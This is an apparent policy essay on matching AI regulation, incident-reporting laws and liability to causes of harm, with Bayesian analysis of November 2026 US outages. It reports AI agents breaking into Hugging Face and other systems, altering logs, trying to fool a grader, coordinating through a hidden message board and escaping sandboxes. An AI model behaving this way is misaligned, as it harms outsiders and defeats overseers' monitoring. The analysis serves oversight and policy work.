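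Assuming that a harmful act was an error made sense when models failed constantly. The usual reply is that this assumption makes less sense as models become more competent, because a competent model seldom does something complicated by mistake. Suppose a break-in takes ten steps, and a confused agent has a one-in-five chance of getting each step right. It would complete the break-in about once in ten million attempts, so confusion is a poor explanation when an agent completes all ten steps. Better models should also misread plain instructions less often.

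By contrast, *The Hot Mess of AI* found that models' errors became less consistent the longer they worked. Both claims can be true, because a capable agent on a long task may choose its methods erratically and still pursue each one with skill. At Hugging Face, agents drifted between projects, misunderstood how they would be graded and broke their own tools, but these errors don't explain why the attack happened, because the agents were working towards a passing score throughout.

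A harmful goal isn't necessarily the best remaining explanation, even if competence makes error and misreading less likely. One of the investigators gave a personal view of the incident on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's repost suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete the task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do it. A more capable agent would be better at all three without needing a harmful goal.

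## Matching policy measures to causes

Different causes of harm call for different remedies, so the table below shows how ten common measures apply to four causes. An incident can have more than one cause.

| Measure | Misuse | Unforeseen capability | Uninstructed action | Side effect of fast progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited access and identity checks | They keep out some hostile users and make others easier to trace. | They limit who can exploit a new skill while people learn about it. | They do little, because a trusted operator's agent can also misbehave. | They slow a product's spread, so people have longer to adjust. |
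| Usage monitoring | It reveals suspicious requests, but only on the developer's own service. | It can reveal a skill that testers missed, once someone uses it. | It can stop an agent early if someone watches the agent's actions live. | It shows which work people give to AI, but prevents no losses. |
| Prosecution | It punishes and may deter people whom the police can identify and reach. | It does nothing, because a model's skill is not a crime. | It rarely fits, because hacking offences usually require a person's intent. | It does nothing, because nobody broke the law. |
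| Testing before release | It shows how much help a hostile user could get. | It finds skills that testers think to look for. | It finds common misconduct but can miss rare acts. | It measures skills, but not how quickly employers will use them. |
| Slower development | It delays new tools for attackers and defenders, and leaves existing ones in use. | It gives testers longer to find each skill. | It gives developers time to fix their training, if they use it. | It reduces the speed that causes the harm. |
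| Containment during tests | It does little, because hostile users mostly work outside tests. | It keeps a newly discovered skill away from outsiders. | It protects outsiders, but only while the tests last. | It does nothing, because the harm comes from ordinary use. |
| Incident reporting | It warns other targets about an attacker's methods. | It warns developers whose models may have the same skill. | It can reveal patterns that no single company would see. | It misses most of the harm, because there is no single incident to report. |
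| Outside audits | They check whether filters and access controls work as claimed. | They check whether the developer ran the tests it promised. | They check containment and monitoring, but not each act as it happens. | They have little to check, because no control failed. |
| Liability | It can make a careless developer pay as well as the criminal. | It rewards looking for dangerous skills, but may excuse a developer that could not have foreseen one. | It can make the operator or developer pay. | It usually fails, because courts rarely compensate people for lawful competition. |
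| Stronger defences | They reduce attackers' success, whichever model the attackers use. | They help if defenders have already fixed the weakness that the skill exploits. | They protect outsiders from stray agents as well as criminals. | They help only in a loose sense, as when retraining softens a loss of income. |

Most of these measures fail in the last column because they target a wrongdoer or a faulty system, and neither is involved when a translator loses work to a good translation model. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural question, about the incentives behind a choice, is more useful there.

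Stronger defences work unusually well against both malicious use and unpredictable AI behaviour. A company that replaces its weak passwords is safer from criminals and from agents like Anthropic's, which mostly got into outside systems through ordinary weaknesses. The drawback is that potential victims pay for protection against a risk somebody else created.

Even careful tests can fail. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a tool that the company Epic made to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. A trial in a working hospital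 would have exposed this problem, which more tests on the same records would have missed.

### Where the measures conflict

Restricting a model to a few trusted users limits misuse, but it also means fewer people can discover the model's faults. A small group may never see a behaviour as rare as the break-ins in Anthropic's July review. A public release would be more likely to reveal such behaviour, but the harm would fall on real people.

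A developer can reduce this conflict by giving independent researchers access on different terms from those it offers customers. A researcher looking for faults needs to run the model thousands of times in a sealed environment and publish the results, and the developer can allow this without making the model available to everyone. But if the developer alone chooses the researchers, it can leave out its harshest critics.

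Building defences quickly can also conflict with testing. Suppose a developer has a model that excels at finding security flaws, and attackers will get an open model with the same skill in 180 days. If the developer tests its model for 60 days before release, defenders have 120 days left to find and fix their own flaws. Skipping the tests would give them the full 180 days but put an untested agent inside the networks they want to protect. A compromise is to let the model read defenders' code during the tests without giving it access to live systems.

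Releasing a model openly helps both defenders and attackers. Defenders can run it on private data, adapt it and study its faults without asking anyone's permission. Attackers can do the same, and the developer can no longer check identities, monitor use or withdraw the model. The hacking tool ARTEX, for example, kept circulating after its developer withdrew it. However, if the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face had been open, outside investigators could have rerun it even though OpenAI had deactivated it.

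Testers may have to switch off a model's filters to measure the most it can do, as both OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute did in July. This gives a better estimate of how useful the model would be to a criminal who got around the filters, but it also makes the model more likely to launch an attack during the test without being told to. Testers who switch off filters therefore need better containment than ordinary users do.

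### What US incident laws assume about cause

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its findings mention both malicious uses and malfunctions. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers must report. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four.

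| Critical safety incident | Must a person intend harm? | What else must be true? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or removal | No, though a thief is the obvious case. | It results in death or bodily injury. |
| Harm from a "catastrophic risk" | No, but some cases depend on what would be a crime if a human did it. | The risk was foreseeable, and could have meant mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss. |
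| Loss of control of a model | No | It causes death or bodily injury. |
| A model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring | No | It shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to produce the behaviour. No actual harm is necessary. |

None of these categories requires a malicious person. That suits a reporting law, because a developer often has to report before it knows the cause. But the word "foreseeable" may create a gap. Both laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

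Suppose an agent destroys $2 billion of property in a way nobody could have foreseen, without physically hurting anyone. The developer could argue that this did not come from a catastrophic risk in the legal sense, and the loss-of-control category would not apply without an injury. The argument would probably fail for a cyberattack, since both laws name cyberattacks as a danger. It might work for a more unusual incident, which is the kind a regulator most needs to hear about.

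The list of crimes also makes intent relevant again. Apart from cyberattacks, the laws cover unsupervised conduct by an agent that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". A human who takes money by honest mistake has not committed theft. So if an agent moves a customer's money to the wrong account, investigators may have to decide whether it made an error or was trying to take the money, even though it has no legal state of mind.

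Most of the 2026 break-ins would probably not qualify as critical safety incidents, since they caused no known injuries or billion-dollar losses. The attack on Hugging Face comes closest to the deception category, because some agents altered their logs and tried to fool what they thought was an automated grader, during a test designed to measure hacking, not deception. A regulator would still have to show that the agents were subverting OpenAI's controls or monitoring, and that this demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk. The narrow scope was partly deliberate. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments limited some of the categories to incidents that actually result in harm.

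New York and California differ more in their reporting deadlines than in their definitions. As Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York requires a report within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. New York's period starts once the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, so the developer can't wait for a full explanation before reporting. Both states require notice to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

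New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also preserves a developer's right to argue that another person, entity or "factor" may be responsible for the harm, so the cause can affect who pays, though not whether the developer must report. The law penalizes failures such as not reporting an incident or not following the developer's own safety framework. A developer that had an accident, reported it on time and followed its framework would owe no penalty under the law for the accident itself.

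### The EU's search for a root cause

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers choose whether to sign, separates the duty to report from the duty to explain. Under the text in EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *AI Act Documents*, the deadline for a first report depends on the outcome, and starts when the developer learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
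- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the removal of a model's weights by an outsider or the model itself
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

A reasonable suspicion is enough, even if the model was only indirectly involved. If the code covered the models involved, an attack like the one on Hugging Face would clearly fall into the five-day category, whether a criminal directed it, an agent acted alone or nobody yet knew.

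The first report need not explain the cause. The developer must update it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must include a root cause analysis covering the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. It must also mention related patterns, such as near misses. The final report would therefore contain close to what an investigator would need to tell misuse from an uninstructed action.

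The code also defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, so no one has to prove a model's motives to show that it deceived. The American laws refer to a model using deceptive techniques to subvert controls, which could lead to an argument about the model's purpose.

Repairs can destroy the evidence that a root cause analysis needs. According to the law firm Freshfields, the EU's AI Act forbids providers from altering a system during an investigation in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes, unless they first inform the authorities. Replacing the faulty component or overwriting its data could break this rule. A provider should therefore copy the system and tell the authorities before repairing it.

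### What Illinois's audits would check

Reporting laws depend on companies telling the truth. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The organisation campaigns on AI policy and opposed making SB 53 the national standard, but its criticism is consistent with the law's text.

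Illinois tried to fill this gap in July 2026 with SB 315. Starting 1 January 2028, the law will require annual independent audits of developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Neither California nor New York requires such audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. An earlier version of the law, the engrossed bill published as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit but lets the developer restrict copying and note-taking.

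In that version, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, explains any important deviations and assesses its internal controls. The auditor does not have to find out why a particular incident happened. A developer could pass an audit by following a weak safety framework perfectly. The framework must describe how the developer handles risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight, but the developer decides how strict to be.

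Such an audit might still have helped at OpenAI. In June, staff received an alert about a test in which agents were using an improvised message board, and let it continue. An auditor who compared OpenAI's written procedures with its response might have found that staff broke a rule or that a needed rule didn't exist. But an annual audit could easily have come too late, since the attack on Hugging Face began two weeks after the alert.

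The penalties are modest for companies of this size. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $3 million is about 0.6% of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share.

### How unpredictability can excuse a developer

A victim who wants compensation has to look to other laws. In a negligence case, the victim must usually show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that the harm was foreseeable. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) explains that the law is meant to encourage people to avoid harm they can foresee, without punishing them for harm they could not have foreseen. It also shows why a developer can't escape liability simply because its model did something bizarre.

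Its example is a 1949 American case in which a worker was cleaning machines with gasoline near an open flame when a rat caught fire and set off an explosion. The employer argued, correctly, that nobody could have foreseen a flaming rat, but it was still liable because anybody could have foreseen a fire from using gasoline in this way. By the same reasoning, if developers know that a type of model behaves erratically, its erratic behaviour is a foreseeable risk, even if nobody could have predicted the particular disaster.

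The result depends heavily on how a court describes the risk. Nobody foresaw that agents would leave messages in a package store and then attack Hugging Face to learn about a grader, so a description that specific would make the harm unforeseeable. But if the risk is only that an AI system might do something harmful, every harm is foreseeable and the test would never excuse anyone. A useful description falls between these, such as the risk that a hacking agent with a route to the internet will attack outsiders. That risk would be very hard to call unforeseeable after the US agencies' October warning about misconfigurations.

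### Liability without fault

Under strict liability, a developer would have to pay for harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which are both subject to strict liability. Courts call such activities abnormally dangerous because they are uncommon and can create large risks for others despite precautions.

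Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that developers currently impose risks on other people without bearing the cost. Strict liability would make them consider that cost before releasing a model, and it would spare courts from deciding what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. Weil says negligence liability only encourages developers to adopt established safety practices, and nobody yet has practices that can make arbitrarily capable AI safe. Strict liability would give developers a reason to invent better practices, because they would expect to pay for every accident.

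Very large disasters are a problem for any form of liability, because a bankrupt company can't pay. Weil's solution is to award punitive damages, on top of ordinary compensation, after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. In his example, an AI system deceives and coerces people into joining a drug trial, and 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury decides that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is

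0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

so each participant would receive $20 million in addition to the $100,000.

The award is 200 times the ordinary compensation, and it depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. If the jury had estimated the chance at 0.02%, the award would have been $2 million each. Weil accepts that the estimate is difficult but points out that regulators must make similar ones, usually before any system has failed. He also admits that courts dislike such high multiples and normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness.

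Another problem is that the calculation makes the developer bear the full $2 billion only if an accident like this is certain to happen. If only one in ten such systems would have a smaller accident first, the expected payment is $200 million, a tenth of the expected harm. Weil acknowledges that his scheme works badly if catastrophes are unlikely to give warning.

The scheme could also make developers more reluctant to record near misses, since each record could become evidence for a huge damages award. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, but those exemptions don't necessarily keep the underlying logs out of a lawsuit.

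### Objections to strict liability

*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) argues that foreseeability is central to strict liability too. A tiger's owner has to pay if the tiger bites someone, because biting is what makes tigers dangerous, but may not have to pay if a visitor trips over the tiger while it is asleep. A developer could likewise argue that a strange accident was not the kind of harm that made its model dangerous.

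Product liability has a similar weakness. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), it has drifted towards negligence for defects in a product's design or warnings. The victim must show that there was a reasonable alternative design or that the warning was inadequate. Liability remains truly strict for manufacturing defects, such as a crack in one bottle from a batch. A language model that harms someone is more like a badly designed product than a cracked bottle, since every copy has the same weights.

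Critics also worry that liability could harm the software industry. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* warns that tort liability could bring the industry's dynamism to a halt. Until now, software developers have been hard to sue, partly because it is unclear what counts as careful development. Kevin Frazier, whose argument appears in Weil's *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), fears that rules that differ between states would stifle innovation and hurt smaller developers. Weil replies that strict liability should discourage only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can subsidise useful AI directly. This reply is persuasive only if courts can estimate the risks reasonably well.

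Strict liability seems easier to defend when it is applied selectively. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) objects to applying it to all AI harm, and Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would decide where it applies by asking what risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. An AI financial adviser fails his test because the remaining risk is a market crash, which the developer can't prevent and insurers can't easily cover. An agent that breaks into strangers' computers is a better candidate for strict liability, because the developer and operator can both make break-ins less likely. Whether insurers could cover that risk is less certain, since one faulty model could attack thousands of companies at once.

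*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) draws on the nuclear industry to propose that AI developers be strictly liable for certain critical accidents, up to a cap, and that nobody else be liable to the victims. The cap would help to keep such risks insurable. It need not make developers more careless, because what a company can afford to pay typically limits its liability anyway. Weil rejects the comparison, arguing that engineers know how to make nuclear plants safe but nobody can write equivalent rules for AI. He wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. Making only the developer liable would also weaken an operator's reason to be careful, which matters when the operator has ignored a warning.

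Liability of any kind does little about the side effects of fast progress. Weil imagines that Meta openly releases a model and Chinese laboratories learn from it. OpenAI then feels pressure to hurry and releases a system that causes harm. Meta's decision contributed to the harm, but no court would plausibly hold Meta liable. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that governments or neutral experts urgently need the power to investigate and reduce the risks in advance. This would address some harms that lawsuits can't, though a regulator would have to judge the danger with less information than a jury has after an accident.

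### Resilience, pacing and refusing to slow down

People who disagree about the main cause of harm tend to disagree about policy. Three positions were prominent in 2026. The diagnosis in the last row is inferred from the US administration's actions.

| Position | Diagnosis | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Build resilience instead of restricting development | Harm comes mainly from the way people deploy AI, and institutions have time to adapt. | Serious harm before deployment, or fast and careless adoption in dangerous settings |
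| Pace frontier development | Models are improving faster than developers can test and control them. | Most harm coming from older, cheaper models, or extra time producing no better safeguards |
| Refuse to slow down | Companies can control their own systems, and delay would cost more than it prevented. | Serious incidents that companies miss despite their voluntary controls |

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. Factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station to benefit much from electric power, because they had to reorganise their buildings and work. In safety-critical fields, they argue, caution and regulation already slow the adoption of AI. They want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, and warn that drastic restrictions would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.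 They don't oppose all regulation, and their examples of it include the new limits on automated trading after the 2010 "flash crash" in the stock market.

Their adoption figures offer some support. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. These figures are more than two years old, so adoption may have changed. The misuse evidence from 2026 also fits their view, because attackers using ARTEX mostly chose cheap models that were good enough, and stronger defences also work against attacks that use such models.

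The attack on Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks arise mainly from deployment, not development, and that the speed of technical progress is therefore not directly relevant. Most of the agents in the attack used a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the attack harmed an outside company during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that better security at both companies would have prevented it, which may be true. That would preserve their case for resilience, but not the idea that the danger begins when a product reaches customers.

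The proposal to pace development addresses that kind of failure. AI company employees called for pacing in a July letter, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI systems across the industry were starting to help improve their successors. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026) lists his three steps: outside evaluators working within AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

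The UK AI Security Institute's July incident supports Amodei's diagnosis, since the institute's risk assessment had fallen behind its models. Extra time could have helped, but only if staff had used it to reassess the risks. Speed was not OpenAI's only problem, since it had weeks of warnings before the Hugging Face attack and missed their significance.

Newer models can also be safer. Mythos 5, for example, tried to escape its sandbox far more often than its successor. A pause that stopped Anthropic from replacing Mythos 5 could have kept the less safe model in use. A sensible pacing agreement would therefore limit increases in capability but allow safety fixes, although the two are hard to separate when both come from further training.

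A developer that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful one, but an agreement among leading companies to slow down could protect them from competition. Antitrust law restricts such agreements, though Weil thinks exemptions may be justified to reduce racing. Amodei has a commercial interest in how any agreement works, so outsiders would need to decide what counts as a safe pace.

President Trump has refused to slow AI development, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But his administration has taken some steps on safety. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed an accord covering internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord* (2026). The accord is voluntary, as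 are the practices that US agencies published in October.

OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents probed government websites, which is evidence that a company can hold back without a law. But voluntary controls can't stop incidents that companies don't notice, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were slow to notice break-ins by their own agents. The case for compulsory rules will be weaker if the accord's auditors get enough access to find such incidents early. If outsiders keep finding them first, it will be hard to argue that companies can supervise themselves at the current pace of AI progress.

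## Deciding while the cause is disputed

Policymakers often have to choose between these measures before anyone has established what went wrong. Between 12 and 17 November 2026, six large organisations in the United States suffered computer failures, four months after AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. Many people suspected hackers, and some suspected AI. Officials had to make public statements while engineers were still looking for the faults.

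### Six outages in six days

The operators all described technical problems. Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, and Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, give most of the explanations below. The last column rates the evidence that a rushed security fix caused the outage.

| Date | What happened | Stated cause | Evidence of a rushed security fix |
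|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft's email and other online services failed for most of a day. | A hidden defect stopped servers from responding under heavy load. | Weak, because the defect dated from July |
| 13 November | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide. | A router installation flooded its network with messages. | None, because this was a planned upgrade |
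| 16 November | Payments at JPMorgan Chase slowed for hours. | A software bug | Moderate, but mostly second-hand |
| 16 November | United Airlines lost some of its applications for pilots for 30 minutes. | United gave no specific cause. | None either way |
| 17 November | The NSA's classified internal network went offline. | Routine maintenance | Fairly strong |
| 17 November | Apple's App Store, iCloud sign-in and staff systems failed. | An internal update | Unclear |

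The most detailed explanation, Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), attributes the failure to a Windows defect in the gateway servers for the company's email service. On 12 November, some servers were offline for maintenance, traffic from Microsoft's meeting software had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. The service could normally have handled all three at once, but the defect made overloaded servers stop responding. The system then sent their traffic to healthy servers around the world, which spread the problem. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026), a separate mechanism that should have contained the failure did not work.

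A fix for the gateways had introduced the defect in July. Load tests missed it, partly because they focused on weaker hardware. Deutscher's article, from two days before the full report, described two bugs instead of one, so even a confident explanation from the first week may change.

The explanation for the flight stoppage took longer and is still disputed. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports the preliminary findings that the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress on 1 December. A technician from L3Harris, the contractor responsible for the network, had failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. He returned on 13 November, unaware that the main fibre-optic line had a fault, and forced the installation through. This flooded a backup copper line with messages, which disrupted radio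 and radar data at 17 of the 22 centres that direct aircraft between airports.

L3Harris instead blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent switch from copper to fibre had made worse. Both accounts could be true, but a bad installation is the contractor's fault, while incompatible equipment is at least partly the manufacturer's. L3Harris said it had asked the manufacturer to modify its software. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the router maker Juniper, said it had received no such request, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026).

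On 2 December, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked for an independent investigation of L3Harris and an audit of the FAA's oversight. He also accused the company of failing to hand over network logs. L3Harris replied that FAA officials had been able to see the logs at its headquarters since 14 November. The two sides disagree about who is to blame, but neither side's explanation involves an attacker or an AI system.

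The banking trouble was smaller than it looked. IBTimes UK's *Chase Bank Outage* describes how complaints on Downdetector, a site that collects user reports, made it seem that four banks had failed at once. Chase had a software bug, and customers of other banks saw delays when they transferred money to or from a Chase account. US Bank said the problem had not directly affected its own systems. It is less clear whether Wells Fargo's systems were affected, because its website carried a notice that online banking was unavailable and the bank declined to comment to Reuters.

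### The denials and the remark about AI

Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero evidence" that hackers, criminals or another state were behind the outages, and that the outages had different causes (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*). Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress he was 98% confident that no adversary was involved (KSL, *Takeaways from Mullin's testimony on cyber outages, the Texas-LSU flight and immigration*).

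Two days earlier, on Fox News, Mullin had suggested that AI was probably responsible. According to *Homeland Security Head Says Huge Outages Are Linked to AI* (Tangermann, 2026), he based this on a conversation with "one guy in the tech industry", whom he did not name. This person thought that programs able to write code and repair themselves were overwhelming systems too old to keep up. Mullin said the idea "kind of makes sense to me". Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, responded that officials should get some facts first.

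The remark also conflicted with Duffy's statement that the FAA's new AI tool for routing aircraft was not at fault. People had blamed AI for the flight stoppage because the FAA had introduced the tool only days before. Bedford's later testimony supports Duffy. An unnamed person's guess, with no log or change record behind it, is almost no evidence of what caused a particular outage.

The evidence for an indirect role is stronger. AI models have been finding security flaws much faster than before, and engineers rush to fix those flaws because attackers have similar models. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff,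 to fix flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model.

Installing more fixes can make outages more common even if each fix is as safe as before. Suppose, for illustration, that each fix has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of bringing down an important system. An organisation that installs 170 fixes has about a 16% chance of at least one outage. With 1,400 fixes, the chance is about 75%. Few organisations install every fix, which lowers their risk, but rushed testing would raise it.

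The NSA outage fits this explanation best. The NSA mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance. But according to Attack of the Fanboy's *NSA internal network used to share classified information faces an outage*, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that the agency had been patching serious flaws discovered the month before in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. He said some systems had not come back up as expected. Both descriptions could be true if the NSA installed the patch during maintenance it had already planned.

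The evidence about Chase is weaker. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* reports that an FBI official traced the bug to a software release the bank had rolled out that morning, but a release can contain many things besides security fixes. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked botched patches to both the bank outages and the NSA's. The Washington Sun, citing three anonymous people, reported that bank executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress the same thing. Stanciuc notes that her outlet had not verified the Sun's report. Warner's office may have heard the same private briefings, in which case its statement and the newspaper's report count as only one piece of evidence.

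Hurried patching doesn't explain the flight stoppage, since the technician had first tried to install the router three weeks earlier as part of a long modernisation programme. It is also a poor explanation for Microsoft's outage, because even if somebody rushed the July fix, the defect then went unnoticed for months. Microsoft denied that "AI tooling" had caused the problem. IBTimes UK's *Apple Blames Internal Update After Outage Hits iCloud and Apple Pay* reports that Apple did not specify which system it had updated.

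Clayton therefore went too far when he attributed the whole series of outages to simultaneous patching and upgrades (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*, 2026). His explanation is also hard to reconcile with the official position that the outages were unconnected. If several organisations were rushing for the same reason, their outages shared a cause, though not an attacker. For the NSA, that cause would be a side effect of fast AI progress, because models found flaws faster than engineers could safely repair them.

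Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, was more careful. He said in a statement that the evidence so far pointed towards legitimate efforts to secure systems, but that "we still need to get to the bottom of these incidents" (Republic World, *NSA Internal Network Goes Offline Amid Week Of US System Outages*).

### Combining the evidence with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is a formula for changing a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 5%, for example, is the same as odds of 1 to 19. The rule is

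new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is equally likely either way and should change nobody's mind.

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the November outages were a coordinated attack. All the numbers are illustrative. Before the outages, she puts the probability of such an attack that week at 5%. She thinks a cluster of outages like this one is 10 times more likely with an attack than without one. She then learns that nobody has found hostile traffic or claimed responsibility, which is 20 times more likely without an attack. Finally, the operators confirm separate faults, which is 5 times more likely without an attack.

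| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of an attack | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| A cluster of outages | 10 | 10 to 19 | 34% |
| No hostile traffic and no claim of responsibility | 1/20 | 1 to 38 | 2.6% |
| Separate confirmed faults | 1/5 | 1 to 190 | 0.5% |

Someone who knew only about the cluster had good reason to worry about a one-in-three chance of an attack on the country, even though it was more likely that there was no attack. Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) reports that when Mullin first gave his figure of 98%, on Fox News, he cited the lack of hostile traffic and of any claim of responsibility. His remaining 2% of doubt is close to the analyst's 2.6%, but he didn't explain how he reached it, and the match is partly luck.

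The last step in the table assumes that the two reassuring findings are independent when there is an attack, so an attack that leaves no visible traffic is no more likely than any other to cause damage that looks like ordinary faults. If 50 of 1,000 attacks leave no visible traffic and 200 look like ordinary faults, independence means that 10 do both. If we also assume, for simplicity, that both findings always appear when there is no attack, then together they are 100 times more likely without an attack than with one, which gives the 0.5% in the table.

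But an attacker skilled enough to hide the traffic could probably also disguise the damage as a failed update. If all 50 of the stealthy attacks look like ordinary faults, the analyst learns nothing from the confirmed faults, and the probability of an attack stays at 2.6%. If half of them do, it falls to about 1.3%. An attack is still unlikely in either case, but the analyst could be overconfident by a factor of five.

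Both findings can also be unreliable because the same people produced them. Hanson notes that the affected organisations have largely investigated themselves. If a bank's engineers miss an intruder in their logs, they may then blame a bug for what the intruder did. An outside investigator with separate access to the logs would make the findings more independent, and so more convincing together.

The likelihood ratio for the cluster is the least certain number in the calculation. An analyst who counted four failed banks would overestimate how unusual the week was. News editors also look harder for outages after a big one, and United's half-hour problem, which affected fewer than 150 flights, might otherwise have got little national attention. If a wave of patching was already making outages more common, a cluster was more likely even without an attack. Lowering the ratio from 10 to 3 reduces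 the probability of an attack after the cluster from 34% to 14%, before any reassuring evidence arrives.

These findings barely count against Mullin's suggestion about AI, because if a company's own repair agent had broken its system, there would be no hostile traffic and nobody to claim responsibility. To test it, investigators would need the history of changes to each system and a record of whether a person or an agent made them.

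### Choosing a measure before the cause is clear

Even with a good estimate of the cause, the best response depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose that AI agents have damaged several companies and investigators can't tell whether criminals directed them. Let p be the probability that this was misuse and 1 − p the probability that it was uninstructed action. A regulator can take only one of three measures. The losses below are invented, in arbitrary units, and include the cost of the measure.

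| Measure | Loss if misuse | Loss if uninstructed action | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits | 40 | 100 | 100 − 60p |
| Containment and testing | 100 | 40 | 40 + 60p |
| Shared logging and reporting | 66 | 66 | 66 |

The expected loss is the average of the two losses, weighted by their probabilities. For access limits, it is 40p + 100(1 − p), or 100 − 60p.

Access limits have the lowest expected loss if p is above about 0.57, and containment and testing if it is below about 0.43. Between those values, shared logging and reporting has the lowest expected loss. At p = 0.5, for example, its expected loss is 66, compared with 70 for either specialised measure. A regulator who knew the cause would never choose logging, because the right specialised measure would lose only 40. Logging is attractive in the middle range because it avoids the loss of 100 that comes from choosing the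 wrong specialised measure.

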